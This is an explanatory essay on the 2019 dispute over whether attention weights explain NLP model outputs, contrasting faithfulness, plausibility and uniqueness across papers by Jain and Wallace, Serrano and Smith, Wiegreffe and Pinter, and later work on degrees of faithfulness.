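# Does attention explain a model's output? Uniqueness, faithfulness and plausibility as tests of an explanation

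## What are attention weights, and why did researchers dispute that they explain?

Attention weights are non-negative numbers that sum to 1. A neural network uses them to take a weighted average of its internal representations of the positions in an input. In natural language processing (NLP), which builds computer systems for handling text, a position usually holds a word. For example, a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative ones computes one weight for each word position in the review. A larger weight gives a position a larger share of the average, so many researchers read the weights as a measure of how much each word mattered to the output, and offered them to readers as an explanation. In 2019 several researchers disputed this reading. The disagreement was partly about experiments, but mostly about what counts as an explanation.

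People wanted such explanations for practical reasons. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2020) describes a system that reads a prisoner's court documents and arrest record and recommends for or against bail. If its recommendations depend on the words "white" or "black", its users need to know. Similarly, a physician advised by a program that reads clinical notes needs to know which facts about the patient the advice is based on.

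### The model in dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019) opened the dispute in *Attention is not Explanation* with experiments on fairly small models, most of which had the following design.

The input is a text of $T$ words. Each word enters as a "one-hot" vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. An embedding matrix converts this into a much shorter vector, the word's embedding, which has 300 numbers in most of their models. A word has the same embedding wherever it occurs.

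An encoder then puts the words into context. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads the embeddings in order and updates a running state at each word. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) also reads from the end backwards and joins the two states. The result at position $t$ is the hidden state $h_t$, which carries information from word $t$ and can also carry considerable information from earlier and later words. Wiegreffe and Pinter give the hypothetical example of a vector at "movie" that comes 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good".

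Attention comes next. A small trained function compares each hidden state with a query vector $Q$ and returns a score $s_t$. The query stands for whatever the text has to match, such as the question in a question-answering task. Jain and Wallace report mainly on the "additive" form of this function,

$$s_t = v^{\top}\tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q),$$

where $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold numbers learned in training. (A second common form, the scaled dot product, gave them comparable results.) An operation called softmax turns the scores into weights:

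$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}\exp(s_k)}.$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. If the three words "what a waste" have scores of 1, 0 and 3, their exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 20.09, and their weights are about 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84. A two-point lead in score makes a weight more than seven times as large, so attention over a long text often has a few high weights and many near zero.

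The model then takes the weighted sum of the hidden states, $h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, and passes it to an output layer, $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$. For film reviews, $\sigma$ maps $\theta \cdot h_\alpha$ to a number between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive). Training adjusts the embeddings, the encoder, the attention function and $\theta$ together to bring the outputs close to the correct labels. The ordinary training objective has no term for whether the weights make sense to a person.

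### How the weights became a heatmap

A heatmap shows the input text with each word shaded by its weight or importance score, which here is $\alpha_t$. Jain and Wallace show one for a film review whose writer wondered after fifteen minutes whether to leave the theater and ends by calling the film a waste of time. The model's output is 0.01, about as negative as it can be, and a reader could easily conclude from the heatmap that the word "waste" was largely responsible.

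The heatmap looked like a ready-made explanation because the model already computes the weights to produce its output, so no extra calculation or second model is needed. It is also easy to read, since each word gets one number, which is its share of a whole. The weights are a working part of the network, because the output layer receives the text only through the average that they define. A heatmap therefore seemed more likely to describe how the model works than an explanation made up afterwards.

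Researchers widely treated attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace list papers from 2015 to 2017 that presented attention as a source of interpretability, and add in a footnote that one of them had done the same in 2016. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found researchers using the weights to debug individual decisions and to identify traits of whole datasets.

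The shading is drawn over words, but each weight applies to a hidden state, which can also contain information from other words. If a fifth of the vector at "movie" comes from other words, then a dark patch over "movie" credits that word with influence that belongs partly to its neighbors. This problem with the display is separate from whether the weights explain the output.

### The exchange of 2019

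Jain and Wallace published their paper in June 2019, at a computational linguistics conference in Minneapolis. They thought the use of heatmaps relied on the assumption that the words with high weights are responsible for the output. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested this assumption. They reasoned that if attention does explain a model's output, two properties should hold.

1. The weights should correlate with other measures of how important each word is.
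2. Different weights should produce a correspondingly different output. If they do not, the alternative weights have as good a claim to be the explanation as the original ones.

They tested for both properties in text classification, question answering and natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Neither property held consistently. To test the second, they shuffled the weights and often found that the output hardly changed. They also searched for rival attention distributions, meaning very different weights that produce nearly the same output, and often found them.

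Serrano and Smith independently raised a similar worry in a paper from the same summer, but they asked a narrower question. They set aside what the encoder does to the words and asked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly by importance, which they regarded as the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet. They removed weights from trained classifiers, checked whether the output changed, and concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator". Their verdict is milder than the title *Attention is not Explanation*, and it concerns a weaker claim.

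Yuval Pinter, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, answered Jain and Wallace in a blog post on Medium. Jain and Wallace took an active part in the online discussion that followed, and uploaded a revised version of their paper that dealt with some of the post's points. Pinter and Sarah Wiegreffe, a fellow student, then expanded the post into a full paper, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), which includes its own experiments and addresses the revised version. It appeared at a conference in Hong Kong in November 2019.

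Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that Jain and Wallace had failed to show that attention does not explain a model's output. They did not set out to prove that it does, which is why their title has a double negative. They objected partly because the rival weights came from outside the trained model, and partly because a heatmap may offer one explanation among several. They wrote that whether attention explains an output depends on which kind of explanation someone wants, and they separated two kinds that earlier work had conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and some studies measure it as agreement with the words that people would pick.

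An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. In their later article for lay readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine a system that forecasts rain and gives the thunder god's anger as its reason. Hardly anyone would find this plausible, but if the system does base its forecasts on that belief, the explanation is faithful, and the system's designers need to know it.

### The first test: do the weights agree with other measures?

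The first property was the less disputed of the two. Jain and Wallace tested it by comparing the attention weights with two other ways of scoring words.

One measure uses the gradient of the output with respect to a word's input, which is the rate at which the output would change under a very small change to that input. A large gradient marks an influential word. Jain and Wallace computed the gradient with the attention weights held fixed, arguing in an appendix that this measures how much a word matters given the amount of attention the heatmap shows for it. For the other measure, leave-one-out, they deleted one word, ran the model on the rest, and recorded how much the output changed. They measured this change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. With only two classes, it equals the change in the probability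 of either one.

Each measure ranks the words of a text, and so do the attention weights. Kendall's $\tau$ compares two such rankings by going through every pair of words and checking whether both rankings put them in the same order. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

so that 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means complete reversal. The table gives the mean $\tau$ between attention and each measure for five of the datasets. Where a cell has two figures, they belong to the two classes that the model can output.

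| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention and gradients | Averaging encoder: attention and gradients | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (single sentences) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
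| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients order about 68 or 69 of every 100 pairs of words the same way, where chance would give 50. On 20 Newsgroups the figure is 54 for one class and 56 or 57 for the other, which is close to chance. The highest mean $\tau$ between the BiLSTM's attention and gradients on any dataset was 0.47. Leave-one-out gives similar results, which matters because it does not depend on the debatable decision to hold attention fixed.

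Many of these weak correlations are statistically significant, but significance is a poor measure of their strength. The diabetes summaries average 1,858 words, which makes even a weak correlation easy to distinguish from chance. On 20 Newsgroups, where texts average 115 words, the correlation with gradients was significant in only 31% of texts for one class and 48% for the other.

The middle column of figures shows results for the averaging encoder, which replaces the BiLSTM with a small layer that processes each embedding by itself, so that $h_t$ contains only word $t$. With this encoder the correlation rises to about 0.65 on IMDB and, more strikingly, on 20 Newsgroups too. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises in the encoder. Once the BiLSTM has spread a word's information over its neighbors, a weight on $h_t$ is no longer a weight on word $t$, whereas gradients and deletions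 still refer to the word. Serrano and Smith also found attention a better guide in models without an encoder. Jain and Wallace expected the higher agreement but discounted it because insight into such simple models is arguably not very useful. That seems too dismissive, since they also remark that the simple models classify about as well as the BiLSTM (though they do much worse at answering questions).

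There are reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as the true measure of importance; they argued that attention agrees poorly with more than one reasonable measure. Kendall's $\tau$ can also be low for heatmaps that look similar, because it weights the order of two filler words as heavily as the order of "waste" and "the". In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) show a film-review sentence for which six methods shade roughly the same words, yet the average $\tau$ is 0.01.

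Even so, Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing and did not challenge it, noting that gradients and leave-one-out correlate well with each other. Neely and colleagues later argued that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with established methods, after finding that hardly any of those methods agreed with one another on a newer kind of model.

### Models with many layers of attention

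The newer kind of model was a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The models of 2019 had one or two attention layers on top of an encoder, whereas a transformer uses attention in every layer. Each layer recomputes the representation of every token (a word or piece of a word) as a weighted sum over all the tokens, and does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. DistilBERT, the small transformer that Neely and colleagues tested, has six layers of twelve heads. It therefore has 28,800 attention weights for a text of 20 tokens, compared with 20 for the BiLSTM.

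Drawing a heatmap from these requires a rule for combining them into one score per token. Neely and colleagues used a rule called attention rollout, which follows the weights from layer to layer and assumes that tokens mix in exactly the proportions the weights give. The resulting scores correlated weakly with those from five other methods, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. It is hard to tell how much of this disagreement is due to attention, the rollout rule or the other five methods.

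Serrano and Smith noted that attention variants they had not tested, including multi-headed attention, might behave differently. Three years later, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed the dispute in *Is Attention Explanation?* and could point to only a few studies of attention as explanation in models with many heads. They called for more work on how single-headed and multi-headed attention differ. The 2019 results therefore cannot be assumed to hold for transformers.

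## What did each side mean by "explanation"?

An experiment can show that attention does not explain an output only if researchers agree on what counts as an explanation, and in 2019 they did not. Jain and Wallace tested two properties they expected an explanation to have. Serrano and Smith stated a condition for an explanation and tested half of it. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that whether attention explains an output depends on how "explanation" is defined.

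### Which words are "responsible"?

Jain and Wallace want to know why a model made its prediction, and they usually call whatever explains it "responsible". They never define the word, and they use it in two ways that are not quite consistent.

One use of "explanation" appears in "Attention is not Explanation", which discusses a review that calls a film a waste of time. The model's own attention weights favor "waste". The paper presents alternative weights that favor "was" and give the same output, and it concludes that the two words "cannot simultaneously be responsible". Taken literally, this is too strong, since two words can both push a model toward a negative verdict. The argument needs only the weaker claim that each heatmap picks out a different main word and the output gives no reason to prefer either heatmap.

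The other use of "responsible" comes in a passage on models that select a few words and discard the rest before classifying. Jain and Wallace call the selected words responsible "by construction", because the model classifies using only those words. Such a model might well have given the same output from a different selection, so in this use a word can be responsible for an output without being part of a unique explanation.

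Their experiments test in two ways whether the prediction would have been different if the model had attended to other words. The first shuffles the weights 100 times and takes the median change in output, which shows what would usually have happened with different weights. This tests causal necessity, the requirement that the output would have changed had the cited factor been absent or different. The second searches for the most distant weights that preserve the output, which shows whether any rival explanation exists. This tests exclusivity, the requirement that no very different explanation fits the output equally well. The "waste" review fails both tests (the median change after shuffling is 0.006), but a model could easily pass one and fail the other. Even if nearly every shuffle changes the output, some very different set of weights may still preserve it.

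Jain and Wallace also conceded that a rival heatmap may be a second good explanation, in which case attention gives a rationale that is sufficient but not exhaustive. They would prefer a model to highlight all the good explanations, but accept that others may find a sufficient one reasonable. If the rival is also a good explanation, the problem with a heatmap that shades only "waste" is that it leaves something out, which is a complaint about completeness more than uniqueness.

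According to Wiegreffe and Pinter, the demand for one explanation, or a few closely related ones, came with a citation to *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017). That paper offers little support for the demand. It defines an explanation as reliable information about the implicit rules by which a model reached a given prediction, which leaves open how many explanations there can be. The case for uniqueness therefore depends on the argument about "waste" and "was".

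### Two conditions, one tested

Serrano and Smith gave the clearest statement of what interpretable attention would require. They wrote that a model is interpretable only if its explanations both make sense to people and accurately represent the true reasons for its decision. They do not require the decision to be right, so a model that misclassifies a review still counts as interpretable if its explanation faithfully shows which factors led to the error.

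Their tests concern only whether an explanation is accurate about the model's reasons. A heatmap implies a ranking of hidden states. To check that ranking, they removed items from the top down, setting each item's weight to zero and rescaling the rest, until the model changed its decision. The top of a good ranking should be a "minimal necessary set", the smallest group of items whose removal changes the decision. Finding the true minimum would mean trying every subset, and a text of only 30 items has more than a billion. So they compared attention with other rankings, and counted it against attention when removing items in another ranking's order changed the decision with fewer removals.

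This requirement is weaker than exclusivity, because another explanation counts against attention only if it is shorter. Two different sets of the same size can both be minimal, and attention would pass if its ranking led to either of them.

Serrano and Smith returned to the condition about people at the end of their analysis, when they discussed length. Some decisions did not change until hundreds of words had been removed. They remarked that an explanation of that size would be of doubtful use, even if no shorter one existed, because nobody can consider hundreds of words at once. An explanation can therefore be faithful but too long for people to use, even if nobody has found it unconvincing.

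### The definitions Wiegreffe and Pinter borrowed

Wiegreffe and Pinter devoted a section of their paper to the concept of explanation, drawing on earlier attempts to define it. Their use of these works doesn't always match their content, and the differences matter to the argument.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and split the notion in two. Post-hoc interpretability means getting useful information out of a model after the fact, through a verbal explanation, a picture or a similar example, without necessarily learning how the model works. Transparency means understanding how it works, and Lipton distinguishes three senses of it:

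- Simulatability: a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every part of the model, including each input, parameter and calculation, has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for instance that it will reach a unique solution.

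Wiegreffe and Pinter place attention under decomposability and say it provides "(partial) transparency", because it produces an easily understood weighting of hidden states. The transparency is only partial by Lipton's standard, which requires an intuitive explanation of every part of the model and inputs that are individually interpretable. In a BiLSTM, the attention weights are readable, but the hidden states they apply to are not, because each one mixes information from several tokens. Attention doesn't make the steps before or after it any more readable.

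They then match Jain and Wallace's idea of explanation with simulatability, or understanding the model as a whole, which is a poor fit. The film-review model has a vocabulary of 13,916 words and 300 numbers for each, so its embeddings alone contain about four million numbers. Nobody could work through such a model by hand, whatever its attention weights, so under that definition there would have been nothing to test. Jain and Wallace asked only which words led to one particular output. A better term is "local" interpretability, which Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use for knowing the reasons behind a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. They contrast it with "global" interpretability, or knowing which patterns a model follows in general.

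The borrowing that matters most is from *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which defines an explanation as a separate model or rule that is supposed to summarize what a black box does. Such a summary is judged by whether it matches the black box's predictions, not by whether it is plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead attribute to Rudin a definition of explainability as a plausible, but not necessarily faithful, reconstruction of how a model decided.

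Rudin also criticizes explanations for being unfaithful. Suppose a program predicts future arrests from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with the rule that a person will be arrested "because they are black". The rule would fit most of the outputs but misdescribe how the program computed them. Rudin proposes calling such rules summaries or trends, so that nobody takes them for explanations, and recommends models simple enough to provide their own faithful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter also cite Mark Riedl, who, unlike Rudin, supports the view that a plausible story is explanation enough. Riedl values rationales because people justify their own actions in much the same way.

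Attention fits neither of Rudin's categories well. The weights are part of the model, not a separate summary of it, but a BiLSTM with attention is hardly simple. Rudin remarks that knowing which part of an image a classifier uses does not show how it uses that part, and the same is true of attention. Attention weights are never negative, so a dark patch over "waste" does not even show whether the word pushed the output up or down.

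Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter take from Doshi-Velez and Kim a division of interpretability into kinds, based on how much people are involved and how hard the task is. Doshi-Velez and Kim, however, divide the ways of evaluating interpretability. An "application-grounded" evaluation gives explanations to real users doing their real job, such as doctors making diagnoses. A "human-grounded" evaluation gives people a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. A "functionally-grounded" evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure as a proxy.

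Wiegreffe and Pinter correctly describe their tests as functionally grounded. But Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend such tests chiefly where experiments with people have already validated the proxy they use, though they also allow them for immature methods. Wiegreffe and Pinter left the comparison with human judgments to future work. They have better support when they cite the same paper for the advice that researchers should say what kind of explanation a task needs, since Doshi-Velez and Kim do ask for claims and evaluations to match.

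### A conditional answer

Wiegreffe and Pinter use these definitions to give a two-part answer. If an explanation is a plausible rationale, then the objection that attention is not exclusive is "invalid", because a second explanation does not make the first false or meaningless. The test is whether people find the explanation convincing, and Jain and Wallace had not asked any people. This part of the answer is right whether or not Rudin would accept the definition, because whether a patch over "waste" convinces readers does not depend on what other weights would have produced.

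Wiegreffe and Pinter consider the exclusivity requirement "well-defined" if explanation means understanding how inputs lead to outputs. They reason that when a model can produce very different attention weights for the same prediction, looking at those weights does not show how it gets from input to output. They therefore kept Jain and Wallace's idea of searching for alternative weights but changed the method.

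In their conference slides, Wiegreffe and Pinter list "Models' explanations are exclusive" under faithful explainability, and only rationale generation under plausible explainability. On their poster, they place both of the earlier papers under the faithful heading, even though Serrano and Smith's argument did not require explanations to be exclusive. The slides and poster then give three conditions that attention should meet if it is a faithful explanation.

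The condition Wiegreffe and Pinter label "necessary" is that the model should need attention to perform well. To check this, they retrained the models with equal weights on every hidden state and compared their F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the positive cases without raising false alarms. On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On a task of sorting news articles into world and business news, it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was contributing almost nothing, and they dropped that dataset. This condition differs from causal necessity because it concerns the whole mechanism over a whole dataset. A model could need attention on average even if no shaded word in a given text made any difference. The paper treats the condition as a precondition for any type of explanation, including plausible ones, which differs slightly from the talk.

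Another condition is that attention should be hard to manipulate. If trained models can have different attention weights and still give similar predictions, the weights "might be bad for explanation". This condition is a form of exclusivity that can be met to different degrees.

The remaining condition is that the weights should work out of context. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights that the BiLSTM learned and built them into a simpler model that processes each word by itself. On the diabetes records, this model reached an F1 of 0.753, against 0.404 with equal weights. They inferred that the weights contain some measure of a word's importance that does not depend on the model. This counts against the idea that the weights are arbitrary, but it is an odd condition on faithfulness, because a faithful explanation describes how one particular model reached its output. If that model relied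 on misleading words, a faithful heatmap would shade those words and be a poor guide for any other model. Their own example of a weather forecaster that believes in the thunder god is such a model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter may also not hold the conditional position throughout. Earlier in the paper they object that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", without limiting this to plausible rationales. Their reason is that many sets of weights might lead to the same prediction, but the trained model still used one of them. This concerns what happened inside the model, and therefore faithfulness, so it suggests that a faithful explanation need not be exclusive. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two passages is to treat exclusivity as evidence of faithfulness, not as part of its definition. A rival would then be a reason to doubt that the heatmap is faithful, but not proof that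 it is unfaithful. This fits their conclusion that the rivals they found should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

### Where they still differ

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, read all three papers as addressing the same question, whether attention weights faithfully represent each word's responsibility for a prediction. They add that the intended user seems to be a developer, who cares more about what the model does than whether it looks sensible, and they argue that other methods serve this user better. Their reading describes the experiments almost correctly, except that Serrano and Smith tested hidden states, not words. It is less accurate about Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument, half of which defends plausible rationales.

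If all of them were testing faithfulness, most of the disagreement is about which alternative attention weights count as a rival explanation. Jain and Wallace accept any weights that give nearly the same output when put into the trained model. They keep the hidden states and the output layer fixed and change the weights for one text at a time. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that training fits the attention function and the other layers to one another, so detaching the weights damages the model. Detaching them also removes the reason attention looked like an explanation, which was that the model had learned to attend to those words. They also object that the method allows too much freedom. An average film review has 179 weights and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same number.

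They therefore accept rival attention weights only if a complete model produces them. To find such rivals, they train a second model, with one set of parameters for the whole dataset, to keep its outputs close to the original's while moving its attention weights away. They also train the same model from eight random starting points to judge what counts as "very different" weights. The weights for patients without diabetes vary a good deal between these runs, so a distant rival for those patients is less impressive.

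This solves one problem but creates another, because the rival weights now belong to a different model, which may work differently. Ross and colleagues, for example, made 25-pixel images that a network could classify by either of two rules: whether the four corner pixels match, or whether the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. Ordinary training consistently produced a network that used the corners. When they penalized reliance on the corners, training produced a network that used the top row instead. The corners are the correct explanation for the first network and the top row is the correct explanation for the second, so neither explanation is evidence against the other.

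Wiegreffe and Pinter's rival heatmaps come from a second model, not the one being explained, so they count against the original heatmap only if models with the same outputs must reason in the same way. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg spelled out this assumption in 2020. Jain and Wallace's rivals do not depend on it, since they change the attention weights and leave the rest of the original model alone. But Jain and Wallace admit that the model's own attention function might rate those weights as unlikely, and the model would probably never produce them.

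They also differ over whether plausibility is a legitimate aim. Jain and Wallace warn against building "just-so stories" on heatmaps. They mention, as complementary work, a study in which attention weights agreed with human attention, but they don't use it in their tests. Serrano and Smith require an explanation to make sense to people, but never treat that as sufficient. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept plausibility as a separate aim with its own tests, and say that neither side's results invalidate earlier work that pursued it.

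This last disagreement is smaller than it looks. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote for lay readers a year later that plausible explanations are nice for building trust but reveal little about how a model decides, and that cases like bail and medical diagnosis badly need faithful ones. Lipton had already warned that explanations designed to satisfy people can turn out "misleading but plausible", and compared them to justifications of admissions decisions that cite "leadership" and hide discrimination. The remaining disagreement is mostly about labeling. Rudin would not call an unfaithful account an explanation, while Wiegreffe and Pinter would allow the term as long as researchers say which kind they are offering.

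| Authors | Must the explanation be unique? | Must what it cites be necessary? | Does plausibility count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and Wallace | Yes, though they accept that others may settle for a sufficient explanation | Yes: different weights should change the output | Not part of their tests |
| Serrano and Smith | No, but there should be no shorter one | Yes: removing the top-ranked items should change the decision | Yes, but only together with faithfulness |
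| Wiegreffe and Pinter, on plausible rationales | No | Only in that the model must need attention to perform well (in the paper, not the slides) | Yes: it is the aim, and people must judge it |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter, on faithful explanations | Yes in the slides; in the paper, rivals are a reason for doubt | The model must need attention to perform well | No |
| Bastings and Filippova | They set no such condition | They set no such condition | Little, if the user is a developer |

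## What does it take for an explanation to be faithful?

The 2019 experiments mostly tested faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the way the model reached its output. This definition is hard to apply. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two such processes, and found that the field had no standard answer.

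A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and a computer can print every one of them. The printout would be perfectly faithful because it omits nothing, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the model. A useful explanation must be far shorter than the model, so it has to leave out almost everything, and the definition of faithfulness doesn't specify what it may leave out. A heatmap keeps only one number per word. Whether those numbers accurately reflect the model's process depends on what a reader should conclude from them, which researchers often left vague.

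### Three assumptions behind the tests

Researchers had no definition of faithfulness, so they devised tests for properties they thought a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed these tests and traced them to three assumptions, which they presented for others to examine without endorsing them.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same decisions, so a researcher can refute a method by finding one such pair. The assumption also implies a test for explanations that can make predictions themselves, such as a short decision tree that stands in for a neural network. If the tree's decisions differ from the network's, the tree is unfaithful. Researchers call how often the two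 agree *fidelity*.

The *prediction assumption* is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Again, one counterexample is enough to refute a method, but proving it faithful could mean checking the entire input space. Researchers can test methods on images by shifting every pixel value by a constant and seeing whether the explanation changes while the output stays the same. Text is harder to test this way because words can't be changed by small, continuous amounts.

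The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that their contributions are independent. If this holds, a heatmap can be faithful under certain circumstances. A researcher can test a particular heatmap by deleting the words it ranks highest and checking whether the output changes, which is roughly what Serrano and Smith did with hidden states. Independence is doubtful, though, because "not" makes a review more positive in "not bad" and more negative in "not good". A single number for "not" cannot show that its effect depends on the word that follows.

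Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace under the prediction assumption, since the rival attention weights are different explanations of nearly the same decision on the same text. The assumption fits this experiment only loosely. Read strictly, it counts against a method that returns different explanations for similar inputs, but a trained model returns only one heatmap for a given text, and Jain and Wallace supplied the rival weights themselves. A stricter test would replace "film" with "movie" in a review and check whether the model's own weights shift to other words while the output stays the same. Jain and Wallace's argument also depends on the premise that weights the model did not produce can count as its explanation, which is part of the question of uniqueness.

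Wiegreffe and Pinter's rivals, which come from a second model, depend more on the model assumption.

### Two ways to sort a list

The model assumption is false, and two simple computer programs are enough to show this. Insertion sort goes through a list from left to right and slots each number into its place among the numbers it has already passed. Selection sort looks for the smallest remaining number and swaps it to the front of the remaining part. Here is what each does with the list 3, 4, 2, 1:

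| | Insertion sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| After step 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| After step 2 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| After step 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The two programs give the same output for this list and every other list of numbers, a much closer match than two neural networks ever reach. But the explanation "it began by putting the 1 in front" is faithful only to selection sort, because insertion sort moves the 1 last.

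Both programs could be said to do the same thing at a coarser level, since both put numbers in ascending order. If "reasoning process" means only which outputs go with which inputs, the model assumption is true by definition. But people who ask how a model reached its output want more than a description of its outputs.

Language models can differ in the same way. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made such pairs by editing the facts stored in a model. For example, one version has Berlin as the capital of France and the other has London. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons.

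Finding two models with matching outputs and different explanations therefore does not prove that the explanations are unfaithful. Insertion sort and selection sort, for example, produce the same sorted list through different steps, and a method that reports this difference is correct. Likewise, the heatmaps of Wiegreffe and Pinter's second model and the original model could both be faithful, each to its own model, or both be unfaithful. Their experiment shows that the outputs do not determine the heatmap, but showing whether a heatmap is faithful requires other evidence.

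One half of the model assumption does hold. Leaving randomness aside, models that reason identically must give identical outputs, so a difference in outputs proves a difference in reasoning. Fidelity checks need only this half, and a well-known test of image classifiers also starts from it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes how Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps, which shade pixels as heatmaps shade words, from a properly trained network and from one trained on random labels. The second network could do no better than guess, yet many methods gave both networks very similar maps, and only two methods passed all the checks. The similarity is evidence against those methods but not quite proof, because later work found that a network's structure alone can produce explanation-like maps for some tasks.

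The prediction assumption also fails for some programs. Many standard sorting routines use insertion sort for short lists and another algorithm for long ones, so adding one number to a list can change all the steps. An explanation method that gave similar explanations for the two lists would then be unfaithful.

Intervening on a process can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit its outputs equally well. If someone overwrites the first number with a 9 after step 2, insertion sort ends with 1, 9, 3, 4 and selection sort with 9, 2, 3, 4. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a similar check on a language model. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal feature associated with Texas that became active before the answer "Austin", and when they replaced it with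 one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong explanation would probably have predicted an effect that failed to appear. But the features came from a more readable substitute that the researchers had trained to imitate the model, so the explanation still rests partly on matching outputs, as Šekrst and Geld point out.

### Why settle for degrees?

Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that most papers treated faithfulness as all or nothing. A researcher would find a case where one of the assumptions breaks down for a method and conclude that the method is not faithful. They thought this unproductive because every method will fail such a test, and they called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. By the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two), the explanation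 will differ from the reasoning on some inputs.

The pigeonhole argument proves less than Jacovi and Goldberg suggest. It shows that short explanations are incomplete, which was already known, but not that they are inaccurate. There are many more possible computations than short explanations, so some different computations must share an explanation, but a shared explanation can still be true. "It compared numbers and moved them" is accurate for both sorting programs. Experience supports Jacovi and Goldberg better, because neural networks respond to their inputs in highly nonlinear ways and researchers keep finding inputs on which a given explanation method goes wrong. This is a strong reason to expect errors from heatmaps, which assign one number per word whatever the model is doing. It is a weaker reason to expect errors from a modest claim such as "the verdict would still be negative without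 the word 'waste'", which anyone can check by running the model.

They proposed replacing the yes-or-no notion of faithfulness with degrees, which could vary across models and tasks or across inputs. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. A method that fails in general might still be reliable for a particular group of similar texts, or even for one text. They wanted to be able to say when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice", but left the formal definition and the measurements to others.

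If faithfulness is a matter of degree, a company whose heatmaps fail a test could reply that they are still faithful to some degree, and no result could contradict it unless somebody had fixed a scale and a minimum score in advance. Going back to a yes-or-no notion would not help much, because yes-or-no tests also need cut-offs, such as how different a rival's weights must be and how close its output must be. A graded notion at least makes the cut-off visible. It also allows a stricter cut-off where more is at stake, so an explanation of a bail recommendation could need a higher score than one for a film review.

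"Degree" is also ambiguous. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to measure both the extent to which an explanation is faithful and the likelihood that it is. A method that is slightly off for every defendant could have the same average score as one that is exactly right for 95% of them and entirely wrong for the rest. The average would be little use to a defendant whose explanation is entirely wrong.

The harder problem is how to measure degrees of faithfulness. Engineers can call a thermometer accurate to within two degrees because they can compare it with a better one, but researchers have no independent record of a model's reasoning to compare an explanation with. Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures plausibility instead. The case for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree therefore depends on whether researchers can find reliable measures.

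### Measures that disagree

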